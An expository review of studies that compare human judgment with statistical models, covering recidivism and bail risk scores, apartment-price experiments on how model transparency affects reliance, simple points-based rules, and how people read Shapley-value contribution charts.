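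The descriptions contained seven facts: the defendant's age and sex, the current charge, whether it was a misdemeanour or a felony, and the numbers of adult crimes, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours on record. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right. They earned $1, plus $5 if they got more than 65% right. Twenty people judged each defendant. A second group did the same task but was also told the defendant's race.

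| Forecaster | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Predicting that nobody reoffends | 52% |
| Average participant | 62% |
| Majority of 20 participants | 67.0% |
| Majority of 20 participants who knew the defendant's race | 66.5% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% |

Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that an additive model using the same seven facts did about as well as COMPAS, with 66.6% accuracy against 65.4%. Dartmouth reports that a model using only age and number of prior convictions also matched COMPAS.

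The crowd's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of COMPAS, but the average participant did significantly worse, as Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. Dressel and Farid called the individuals' accuracy "just barely" lower, but the comparison with individuals is more relevant to judges, who usually decide alone.

Individual participants ranged from 38% to 80% correct, but this is weak evidence that some were much better forecasters than others, because each judged only 50 defendants. If 400 people all had a true accuracy of 62%, luck alone would typically spread their results from about 42% to 82%. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, nevertheless takes the range as a warning against relying on any one person.

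Bansak's main criticism concerns calibration. Risk estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the defendants given a 70% risk reoffend. He used the share of the 20 participants who predicted a new crime as the crowd's risk estimate. These estimates were too often close to 0% or 100%, and both an additive model and a more complex one were better calibrated. Part of the problem was probably that participants could only answer yes or no. If all 20 think a defendant's risk is 60%, they will all answer yes, and the crowd's estimate will be 100%.

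### When people and COMPAS disagree

Tan and colleagues checked whether the crowd and COMPAS were right about the same defendants. They counted the crowd as predicting a new crime if at least 10 of the 20 participants predicted one.

| | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.0% |
| Only COMPAS right | 16.2% |
| Only the crowd right | 15.9% |
| Both wrong | 18.9% |

If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong about only 12% of defendants. They were both wrong more often than that because both relied heavily on prior offences and age. The defendants they both classified correctly were easy to classify. Those who reoffended had 7.9 prior offences on average and were about 30 years old, while those who did not had 0.34 and were about 41. Among the defendants they both got wrong, prior offences and age did not distinguish those who reoffended from those who did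 not.

The crowd gave more weight than COMPAS to prior offences and to whether the current charge was a felony, and about the same weight to age. It was better at identifying people who reoffended (68% against 62%) but worse at identifying those who did not (64% against 69%).

If the crowd had overridden COMPAS every time they disagreed, it would have corrected 159 predictions per 1,000 defendants and made 162 correct ones wrong. Tan and colleagues tried to combine the crowd's and COMPAS's predictions more effectively by training models on the cases where they disagreed. The best model used the defendant's facts and both scores, and had an AUC of 0.60. A model without the COMPAS score reached 0.59. Combining the two predictions therefore added little, at least when people had only a short description of the defendant.

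Holsinger and colleagues argue that Dressel and Farid gave their participants an advantage by selecting relevant facts for them and training them with feedback. Judges usually have neither kind of help.

### Feedback, rare outcomes and longer lists

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and varied these conditions in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Their 645 online participants made 32,250 forecasts. Participants chose a probability from a 30-point scale instead of answering yes or no, and their bonus depended on the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Someone who chose 15% scored 0.98 if the defendant was not arrested and 0.28 if he was. Under this rule, people earn the most on average when they state the risk they believe in.

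Two of the four experiments used the 1,000 Broward defendants. Participants forecast any new arrest in one and an arrest for a violent crime in the other. The researchers turned the probabilities into yes-or-no predictions at a threshold of 50%.

| | Any arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants arrested | 48% | 11% |
| Correct: people without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Correct: people with feedback | 64% | 83% |
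| Correct: COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Correct: additive model | 68% | 89% |

The results for any arrest were close to Dressel and Farid's. Removing feedback lowered people's accuracy by only two points, so feedback can't explain most of their success in the original experiment. This comparison suggests that other conditions mattered more, such as the short list of facts and an outcome that happened to almost half the defendants, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the success a likely artefact of the feedback.

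Feedback mattered much more for violent arrests. Without it, people were right about 60% of defendants, although predicting that nobody would be arrested would have been right about 89%. At most 11 of their 40 mistakes per 100 defendants can have been people they wrongly expected to stay out of trouble. At least 29 must have been false alarms. The participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers told them repeatedly how rare such arrests were. With feedback, they gradually predicted fewer arrests. (The figures for people with feedback come from the last 10 of their 50 forecasts.)

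This mistake concerns the general level of risk, and someone can make it and still rank defendants well. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured ranking, using only participants who received no feedback. People and additive models generally ranked defendants about equally well when they had the same short list of facts.

The other two experiments tested the effect of a longer list. They used records from two other states, where officials had assessed people with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a widely used tool that covers work, friends, substance use and other topics. Some participants saw only a person's age, sex and number of past arrests. Others saw the age and sex followed by ten sentences in random order, one for each LSI-R topic. One sentence said that the person "has a serious drinking problem that interferes with work".

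Suppose a probation service can supervise only half of the people on its list and chooses those it considers riskiest. Choosing at random would include about 50% of those who go on to reoffend. These are the results with the longer descriptions.

| Who ranked the people | State where 9% returned to prison or jail | State where 29% were rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58% | 57% |
| LSI-R | 74% | 62% |
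| Additive model | 80% | 66% |

The models ranked people better with the longer list than with the short one, but participants improved little or not at all, though they did not get much worse either. Participants may have ignored most of the extra facts, or learned something from some and given too much weight to others. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

Yes-or-no accuracy hid the value of the extra facts because few people in these records had a risk above 50%. The best prediction was therefore almost always "no", however much a forecaster knew. Ranking people by risk showed that the models could distinguish a 5% risk from a 20% risk better than the participants could.

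The additive models gained from the longer list just by weighting the facts and adding them up. Nobody gave the participants weights or told them how much a drinking problem overlaps with a criminal record.

These results fit earlier research. Tan and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, which found that statistical predictions were on average 10% more accurate than human ones. But in the three studies of reoffending that measured accuracy, people and statistical methods did about equally well. The length of the list might explain some of this variation.

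Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could ask judges to record their estimates of risk and later tell them who reoffended. A judge might learn that only a small share of the people she considered high-risk had reoffended. This feedback could correct a tendency to overestimate risk, but the researchers expect it would be harder to improve how judges rank defendants by risk.

### Bail decisions in New York

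Judges at a hearing are in a different position from online participants reading a description of ten facts. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared real bail decisions in New York with the predictions of boosted decision trees, the same kind of model as XGBoost. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. The risk was mainly of failing to return to court.

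Kleinberg and colleagues found that strict judges jailed more people than lenient judges did, from across the whole range of predicted risk. Many of these additional defendants were less risky than others whom the same judges released. If the judges had differed only in how much risk they would accept, the strict ones would have jailed everyone the lenient ones jailed, and then the riskiest of the rest.

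The judges' mistakes depended on how serious the current charge was. They tended to release high-risk defendants when the charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious. For example, a judge might release a man with a long history of missed court dates because he was arrested for shoplifting, but keep a man with no record in jail because he was charged with assault.

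Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated, using simulations, that the court could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people if it followed the algorithm, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time.

### Missing outcomes and other aims

Such estimates are difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if they had been free. A simple solution is to assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, as Stevenson and Doleac (2024) did in a simulation for Virginia. But if a judge jailed someone because of a threat he made in court, that person may be more dangerous than the recorded facts suggest. The simple method would then underestimate the risk of releasing people like him.

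Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the court assigning cases to judges at random. Suppose, for example, that two judges each hear 1,000 cases, and the lenient one releases 900 defendants while the strict one releases 800. Random assignment makes the two sets of 1,000 defendants similar on average, even in facts that nobody recorded. The algorithm then selects the 100 riskiest of the 900 defendants the lenient judge released.

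The outcomes for all 900 are known. Suppose 180 of them missed court, including 60 of the 100 the algorithm would have jailed. Jailing those 100 would have left 800 people released, of whom 120 missed court. If 150 of the strict judge's 800 missed court, the algorithm chose the additional people to jail better than she did.

This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, but it only covers decisions to jail more people than the lenient judge did. It can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For those defendants, the researchers ran simulations under several assumptions about how much judges knew beyond what was in the records, so the estimated benefits of following the algorithm depend partly on those assumptions.

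Judges' decisions may also reflect aims other than preventing missed appearances or new crimes, such as fitting a sentence to the offence. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by studying bail decisions, where the law told the judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. A judge might still prefer to release people with jobs or families because jail would harm them more, but the algorithm's advantage remained when the researchers took employment and marital status into account.

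Rambachan (2024) used the same data but made weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, and the others may have made them too. Replacing judges' decisions with a statistical rule only where they made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to judges. Whether replacing every decision was better depended on how one weighs the harm of jailing people against the harm of releasing them.

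Algorithms do not always outperform judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the decisions of judges working alone with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, in cases where judges chose between release on a signature and a small or large cash bail. The recommendations led to more errors than the judges' own decisions, mainly because the recommendations were too harsh. This is stronger evidence against the recommendations than against the score behind them, because a recommendation also depends on where the threshold is set. A tool could rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail too often.

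### What could explain the gap

When people do worse than models, a poor grasp of how factors combine is only one possible reason. They may also have aims other than accuracy. The online experiments largely rule this out, because participants earned money for accuracy and had no defendants to punish or protect. Court data cannot rule it out completely, even for bail. A judge might give more weight to a serious charge because the next offence could be worse, even if she doesn't think another offence is more likely.

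Additive models were enough to beat the online participants, so missed interactions are not needed to explain those results. In New York, the algorithm could use interactions, which may account for some of its advantage. They seem unlikely to be the main reason, since complex models rarely predict reoffending much better than additive ones.

Inconsistency probably matters in court. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges did. This resembles Goldberg's finding that models of clinicians outperformed the clinicians. But a model fitted to many judges also smooths out differences between them, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from removing each judge's day-to-day inconsistency and how much from removing stable differences between judges. The gain from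 averaging 20 participants, from 62% to 67%, is ambiguous for the same reason. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show the same person the same case more than once, as Dhami did with magistrates.

The evidence that people give factors the wrong weights is better. Judges in New York seem to have relied too much on the current charge, and Dressel and Farid's online participants also gave the type of charge more weight than COMPAS did. Those participants were predicting any new crime, so concern about how serious the crime might be can't easily explain their answers. Still, COMPAS is not a perfect standard for how much the charge should count. Wrong weights may also explain why Lin and colleagues' participants gained so little from ten extra facts.

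Distraction is the hardest cause to isolate. If a judge reacts to something unrecorded, such as a defendant's manner in court, her decisions will look inconsistent to a researcher who has only the database. The same is true if she reacts to something useful, such as a credible promise of treatment. Only the defendants' later behaviour could distinguish the two, and researchers cannot observe it for those she jails. Experiments could test distraction directly by adding irrelevant facts to a description. Lin and colleagues recommend this for future studies but did not do it themselves, because every fact in their longer list came from a risk assessment tool.

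## Apartment prices: checking a model with two inputs or eight

A judge using a risk score needs to know when to distrust it, though she doesn't need to out-predict the model every time. Seeing how the model works might help her. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four online experiments where people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so readers can tell the predicted results from those noticed afterwards.

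### One model, presented in different ways

The apartments were on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Participants saw eight facts about each one: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. Some people had a model that used only bathrooms and square footage, while others had one that used all eight facts. Within each group, half saw the model's weights and half saw only its predictions. The two-factor model was:

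price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-factor model gave bathrooms and square footage the same weights as the two-factor model did, and added six more factors. It was hardly more accurate. The researchers chose apartments for which both models predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000, so with one exception, everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments, and only the presentation differed.

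In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. A comparison group had no model.

People who saw the workings of the two-factor model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than others followed an eight-factor model whose workings were hidden. People with any model estimated prices better than people without one, but worse than if they had copied the model's predictions.

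A second experiment, with 750 people, used prices divided by ten in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were much the same.

### The third bathroom

The last two apartments in the test were odd. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the two-factor model priced it at $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom, its predicted price would have been $816,000.

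The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there are. Buyers presumably value a third bathroom much less in a one-bedroom apartment. The value of a bathroom therefore depends on the number of bedrooms, and the model has no term for this interaction. The eight-factor model includes bedrooms but only adds their effect to the others, so it still misses the interaction and gives almost the same price, $1,476,000.

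The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price. The other odd one was real. It had one bedroom and two bathrooms and sold for $649,000, while the two-factor model priced it at $1,190,000 and the eight-factor model at about $1,100,000. (This was the exception to the rule that both models agreed.)

In both experiments, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who didn't. The effect was fairly small, as the published statistics imply a gap of roughly $37,000 in the first experiment, where individual answers typically varied by about $200,000. For the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups stayed about equally close to the model's price, though in an unplanned comparison, people who saw the weights made larger errors about the real price.

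People priced both odd apartments worse when they had a model. They gave higher prices than people without one, whether or not they could see how the model worked.

These results complicate the claim that reviewers must understand how factors combine. People who could see the model's formula understood the model better but corrected its mistake less than people who couldn't see it. Without the formula, people could still correct the mistake if they noticed the bathrooms and knew that a third one adds little value to a one-bedroom apartment. This required understanding how two factors relate in the housing market, but not how the model combines them.

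### Estimating first, and a warning

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw a model's predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers measured "weight of advice", which is how far each person moved towards the model's prediction as a share of the distance between that prediction and their first estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.4. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-factor model and the hidden eight-factor one. Labelling the hidden model a "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

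This time, people who saw the weights corrected the model's errors on unusual apartments about as well as everyone else. Perhaps making their own estimates first had led them to look at each apartment carefully. But everyone in this experiment estimated first, so there was no control group. The researchers had also dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. In the earlier experiments, people who understood the two-factor model had just guessed that it would predict a very high price, and they may have been reluctant to move away from that figure.

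In a pilot for this experiment, people who had seen the model's two weights on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's for a new apartment, before seeing its prediction. They had apparently learned the weights. This supports the idea that judges could learn from a visible points table how much each factor counts, but they might also learn the table's mistakes.

The fourth experiment tested whether people had overlooked the odd features. It used only the two-factor model, and 800 people gave estimates without first guessing the model's prediction. For two apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms, a random half saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination and asked them to take it into account. Among people who didn't get the message, those shown the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prices, as before. People who got the message departed further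 from the model, and showing them the weights no longer made a significant difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. Such a model could pick out a 70-year-old defendant with ten recent arrests. It would miss arrests that belong to someone else unless the mix-up also made the record look unusual.

### Overload or persuasion?

The researchers' explanation is that the numbers on the screen overload people with information and distract them from the apartment itself. The effect of the message fits this explanation, as does the performance of people who saw all eight weights. On ordinary apartments, these people were worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from them and made the largest errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, but it appeared in both of the first two experiments.

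Another possible reason is that the eight-factor model subtracted money for each additional room, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge people may have taken for a mistake. The subtraction was sensible, because the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms already accounted for much of what the room count measures.

If overload explained the errors on the three-bathroom apartment, eight weights should have made them worse than two did, but the difference was not significant in either experiment. Two weights and a constant are also not much to take in. Nor do explanations always make a task more taxing. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people reported slightly less mental effort with explanations of an algorithm that searches for good settings than without them.

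The visible weights may instead have made the price more convincing. A price of $1.5 million looks strange for a one-bedroom apartment, but less so when the screen shows three bathrooms at $350,000 each. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. In its experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some also saw what the photographs and the specifications each suggested separately. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed. Seeing them agree made people follow the advice more, even when it was wrong, while seeing them disagree made no difference. Written explanations did improve people's accuracy.

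We can't use the red message to distinguish overload from persuasion, because it drew attention to the bathrooms, which would counter overload, and also gave people a reason to doubt the price, which would counter persuasion.

An experiment on bicycle rentals is closer to the original design, although it had no deliberately odd cases. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly demand from six factors, such as temperature and time of day. Some saw graphs of how an additive model used each factor. Among those who had to choose whether to rely on the model, 64% did so after seeing the graphs and 60% without them, but the difference was not significant. Average errors were slightly lower with the graphs (109 bicycles against 116), which could also be chance. The researchers calculate that they would have needed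 about 1,300 people to detect such a small effect reliably.

Being allowed to change the model's answers made people more likely to choose it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 74% relied on the model, compared with 51% when they couldn't change its predictions. But even people who could adjust the predictions freely had an average error of 100, while the model's was about 80.

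### Longer explanations

The apartment experiments changed the number of factors and the amount of information on the screen at the same time. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, studied length more directly by asking people to check recommendations against lists of 2, 6 or 10 rules. The same group, as Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), extended the work in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*.

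The rules described what imaginary aliens liked to eat or which medicines suited them, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Depending on the question, they worked out what the system would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decided whether changing one fact would change that answer.

People took about one second longer for each extra rule and about six seconds longer for each newly defined concept, such as a name for a combination of symptoms. They also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was named than when it was spelled out every time, which is surprising if naming is supposed to help people chunk information. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy.

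The kind of question mattered more. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer "what if" questions than to work out a recommendation, and their odds of answering correctly were 30% to 80% lower, depending on the experiment. A judge faces a "what if" question when she wonders whether a defendant would still count as high risk without an old conviction.

These results probably understate the difficulty. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but kept only the 367 who passed the practice questions, and told them to put accuracy before speed. A call screener with a queue of cases might make more mistakes instead of taking longer. The questions also tested only whether an answer followed from the rules. The apartment's $1.5 million price would pass that test, because it follows exactly from the formula.

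Short models aren't always easy to predict, either. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining how it ranked them. People then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They did best when it followed a single familiar concept and applied it as they would, even if it ran on a large language model. When any of these conditions wasn't met, their predictions were close to chance, even for algorithms that only counted certain words. A score built from age and missed court dates may not match any one familiar idea, so a judge would probably need to see the points to predict it, even if there are only a few.

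### The case for fewer factors

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts and hospitals should use models simple enough to understand in the first place. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives this list of rules for predicting an arrest within two years:

```
If aged 18–20 and male: predict arrest
Otherwise, if aged 21–23 with 2–3 prior offences: predict arrest
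Otherwise, if more than 3 prior offences: predict arrest
Otherwise: predict no arrest
```

According to Rudin, this is as accurate as COMPAS. It is also easy to challenge, because anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no record but not for a 21-year-old man with no record.

She mainly argues that a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one when the data are a table of meaningful facts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other. Understanding the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find and correct problems in the data.

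The evidence on reoffending mostly supports her claim, but the claim doesn't hold everywhere. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for the best opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one, and concludes that an accurate opaque model with explanations added can be a good combination.

Rudin also points out that typing errors are more likely on long questionnaires. COMPAS needs over 130 entries, so if 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. About 23% will have an error in the 26 questions used for the general score. With only two factors, 2% of forms would contain an error, although each error could change the score a great deal.

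Rudin's argument about outside information is the most relevant to reviewers. COMPAS does not include how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who can see the whole model at least knows which factors it leaves out.

### A bail rule that fits on a card

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, describe a way to build such models, which they call "select, regress and round". It has three steps:

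1. Select a few factors that together predict the outcome well.
2. Fit a regression to find their weights.
3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is 3 (or another small number), and round each to a whole number.

They applied it to 165,000 non-violent cases from a large American city to predict which defendants would miss a court date. The final rule uses two factors.

| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
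|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or older | 0 | | |

The rule releases anyone with 3 points or fewer and requires bail from everyone else. A 40-year-old who has missed one court date has 3 points and is released, while a 25-year-old with the same history has 4 and must post bail.

Judges had released 69% of defendants without bail. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule would release 79%, while the share of all defendants who miss court would fall slightly, from 13.3% to 13.0%. One reason is that the rule is applied consistently, whereas some judges released over 90% of defendants and others only half. The rule did nearly as well as models that used all 64 available factors.

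The researchers describe this as detaining a third fewer people, but it means a third fewer would face bail, and 45% of those who faced bail under the judges got out before trial anyway. Missing outcomes are also a problem for this estimate, so the researchers repeated it separately for each judge's cases. The predicted share of missed court dates stayed between about 12% and 14%, even for judges who already agreed with the rule nearly 80% of the time.

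Simple rules lose more accuracy on other data. Across 21 public datasets on topics such as credit and heart disease, rules with up to five factors had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

A more important objection is that the bail figures assume the court follows the rule. They don't show that judges would make better overrides with a short table. In the apartment experiments, people could predict the short model's output well but still made its predictions worse on ordinary cases.

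Leaving factors out may even encourage unhelpful overrides. People with the two-factor apartment model could see six facts that it did not use, and nobody told them that including these would barely improve its predictions. Similarly, a judge with a two-factor bail score might adjust it for everything else in the file. But longer lists of factors may make people defer too much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that people depend more on an AI system as the number of variables grows, to reduce their mental workload.

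Whether a short table helps a reviewer therefore depends on what else she knows. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), explanations can help someone who has information the model lacks if they let her compare what she thinks drives the outcome with what drives the model's prediction.

Visible models help more clearly when people check a model before anyone uses it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the weights that $350,000 per bathroom would misprice it. An earlier version of the bail rule had five factors, including unstable housing and the type of defence lawyer. After consulting experts in the prosecutor's office, its designers kept only age and missed court dates, which people generally accept as grounds for a bail decision. Someone reviewing one case at a time might never have noticed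 either problem.

### From apartments to courtrooms

The apartment experiments resemble judicial review only loosely. Participants were members of the public who received a fixed payment, so they had little financial reason to be careful. They used the model for one session, and nobody held them responsible for mistakes. Judges and doctors have training, and might make better use of information about how a model works.

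Evidence about experts is mixed. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) describes a study by Senoner and colleagues in which transparent algorithms helped experts accept accurate recommendations and reject inaccurate ones. But *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased model with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

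In some ways, the apartment task was easier than a judge's. Most people know how bathrooms are used, so they could spot the missing interaction once they noticed the room counts. Few people know as much about how age and a criminal charge jointly affect the risk of reoffending. Large mistakes are also easier to recognize in price predictions. If an apartment sells for half the predicted price, the model was clearly wrong, but a predicted risk of 73% may still have been right if the defendant does not reoffend.

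## Charts that show how much each factor contributed

A table of weights is hard to use when a model has hundreds of factors, and some models have no weights to list. Software can instead explain one score at a time with a chart that has a bar for each factor that raised or lowered the score. These factor-contribution explanations resemble a points table and are almost as informative if the model is additive. If the model has interactions, they can leave out how one factor's effect depends on another, which is the information a reviewer most needs.

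### How Shapley values divide a score

Many of these charts use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners. The best-known software for applying them to models is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

The method starts with none of a person's facts and adds them one at a time, recording how much the model's output changes at each step. The change can depend on which facts came earlier, so a factor's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

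φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, S is any group of factors without factor i, and |S| is the size of that group. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the n factors in which the members of S, and no others, come before i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the factors in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding factor i to S. The sum runs over every S.

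Suppose model A outputs 1 if a defendant has both a pending case and a missed court date, and 0 otherwise, while model B adds 0.5 for each factor. For a defendant with both, the first factor counted under model A adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each factor comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its average contribution is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. Under model B, each factor adds 0.5 in either order. The two models' charts for this defendant are therefore identical.

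Suppose the missed court date in the person's record is actually someone else's. Removing it lowers model A's output to 0 and model B's to 0.5, and a judge who sees only the chart can't tell which will happen. The same chart would also fit a model C that outputs 1 if at least one factor is present, and model C's output would stay at 1.

| Model | Output for someone with both factors | Each factor's bar | Output if one factor is an error |
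|---|---|---|---|
| A: both factors required | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: 0.5 for each factor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: either factor is enough | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The calculation is correct in all three cases. A Shapley value is one factor's share of the score, but the judge wants to know how the score would change if one fact changed, which a counterfactual explanation describes.

When a score is close to additive, the difference between a factor's Shapley value and the effect of removing that factor may be small. The Broward table gives a defendant with all three factors a risk of 73%, compared with 12% for someone with none. Each factor's Shapley value is a third of that 61-point gap, or about 20 percentage points, and removing one factor lowers the risk by 23 points. Few judges would decide differently because of those 3 points.

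The choice of baseline can matter more. Real charts usually compare a person with other people in the data, not with someone who has none of the factors. Suppose 40% of defendants are 31 or younger. Being that young adds 1 to the log-odds in the Broward table, but a young defendant's bar would show only 0.6, because defendants get 0.4 for age on average. If the court discovers that he is 45, his bar changes from 0.6 to −0.4 and his log-odds fall by 1. A judge who subtracted only the 0.6 shown would correct the score too little, even though the model is additive.

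### Call screeners in Colorado

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed a contribution chart with child-welfare staff in Larimer County, Colorado, who decide which reports of suspected abuse to investigate. The county was introducing a score from 1 to 20 that reflects how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, already used a similar score. Larimer's score comes from a LASSO regression, an additive model whose fitting method sets many weights to zero, and its developers trained it on 461 factors.

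The researchers first watched 19 screeners discuss past cases in three teams, with only the score to help them. The teams tended to disregard a score that contradicted their intuition. One team said, "Wish we knew how we got to the score."

The researchers showed the screeners several designs, then tested four displays with 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists. Participants read up to seven real descriptions of suspected abuse, along with computer-generated values for the model's factors, and decided whether to investigate. They then marked which displays had helped.

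| Display | Helpful to screeners (share of cases) | Helpful to scientists (share of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Bars for each factor's contribution | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Outcomes and typical facts of past cases with the same score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| "Sandbox" for changing facts and seeing the new score | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Each factor's importance in the model overall | 0% | 0% |

The sandbox would have immediately shown the difference between models A, B and C, but few participants found it useful. Zytek and colleagues suggest that it helps only people with a specific "what if" question in mind. Screening teams also spend only five to ten minutes on a case, and screeners worried that colleagues would misread the sandbox as advice about what to change in a family.

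The study shows what people liked, but it can't show whether they made better decisions, because the factor values were artificial and there were no real outcomes to compare the decisions with. The researchers saw no sign that screeners used the explanations to correct the model's mistakes. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting a score was that it agreed with their intuition. People who trust a score for this reason are unlikely to notice their own errors by looking at it.

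Since the Colorado model is additive, the only interactions its bars could hide are any that its developers built into the factors. But redundant factors caused confusion. The model included both a child's age and age groups such as "less than 1 year old", so one age factor could have a long bar while another had none. The researchers solved this by combining such factors and adding up their contributions. Missing dates of birth for two parents lowered the score, and one participant couldn't imagine why that would protect a child.

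Zytek and colleagues conclude that understandable factors may matter more to users than a simple model. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. They used SHAP to write short explanations, some based on factors that people had rated as easy to understand. When participants compared two explanations, they chose the ones with understandable factors more often than chance. When they rated explanations separately, the difference was not significant.

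### Reading too much into the bars

People can read every bar correctly and still draw conclusions that the chart doesn't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a neural network that used six factors to score applications for a higher credit card limit. For one applicant, participants saw a chart of Shapley values and two other kinds of explanation, one at a time, and answered the same four questions about each.

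Participants who saw the contribution chart generally identified the most important factors and could say whether each had raised or lowered the score. The chart couldn't show what would happen if a factor increased, but four of the nine participants used the bars to answer that question anyway. One took the three negative bars to mean that the applicant should raise all three factors.

This inference can fail even in an additive model. A pneumonia patient's risk of death is higher when body temperature is very low or very high. If a bar shows only that temperature raised the risk, the reader can't tell whether the patient's temperature was low or high.

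Giving participants more information didn't reliably correct their mistakes. Participants who saw all three explanations side by side often relied on a favourite for every question, and took an apparent match with another explanation as confirmation. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation for each question also left many misreadings uncorrected, because it never pointed out what the first explanation couldn't show.

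The researchers then built a chatbot that did point this out and tested it online with 316 people, about half of whom saw contribution charts. Each person answered ten questions about two new applicants. The chart contained the answer to four of them, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Preparation | Correct when the chart had the answer | Correct when it did not |
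|---|---|---|
| Short written note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that pointed out the chart's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also provided a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Nobody could use the chatbot during the test, so people had learned something they could apply to new cases. They also did better on the questions the chart could answer, so they had not only learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. But some of the gain may come from extra time, since the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others.

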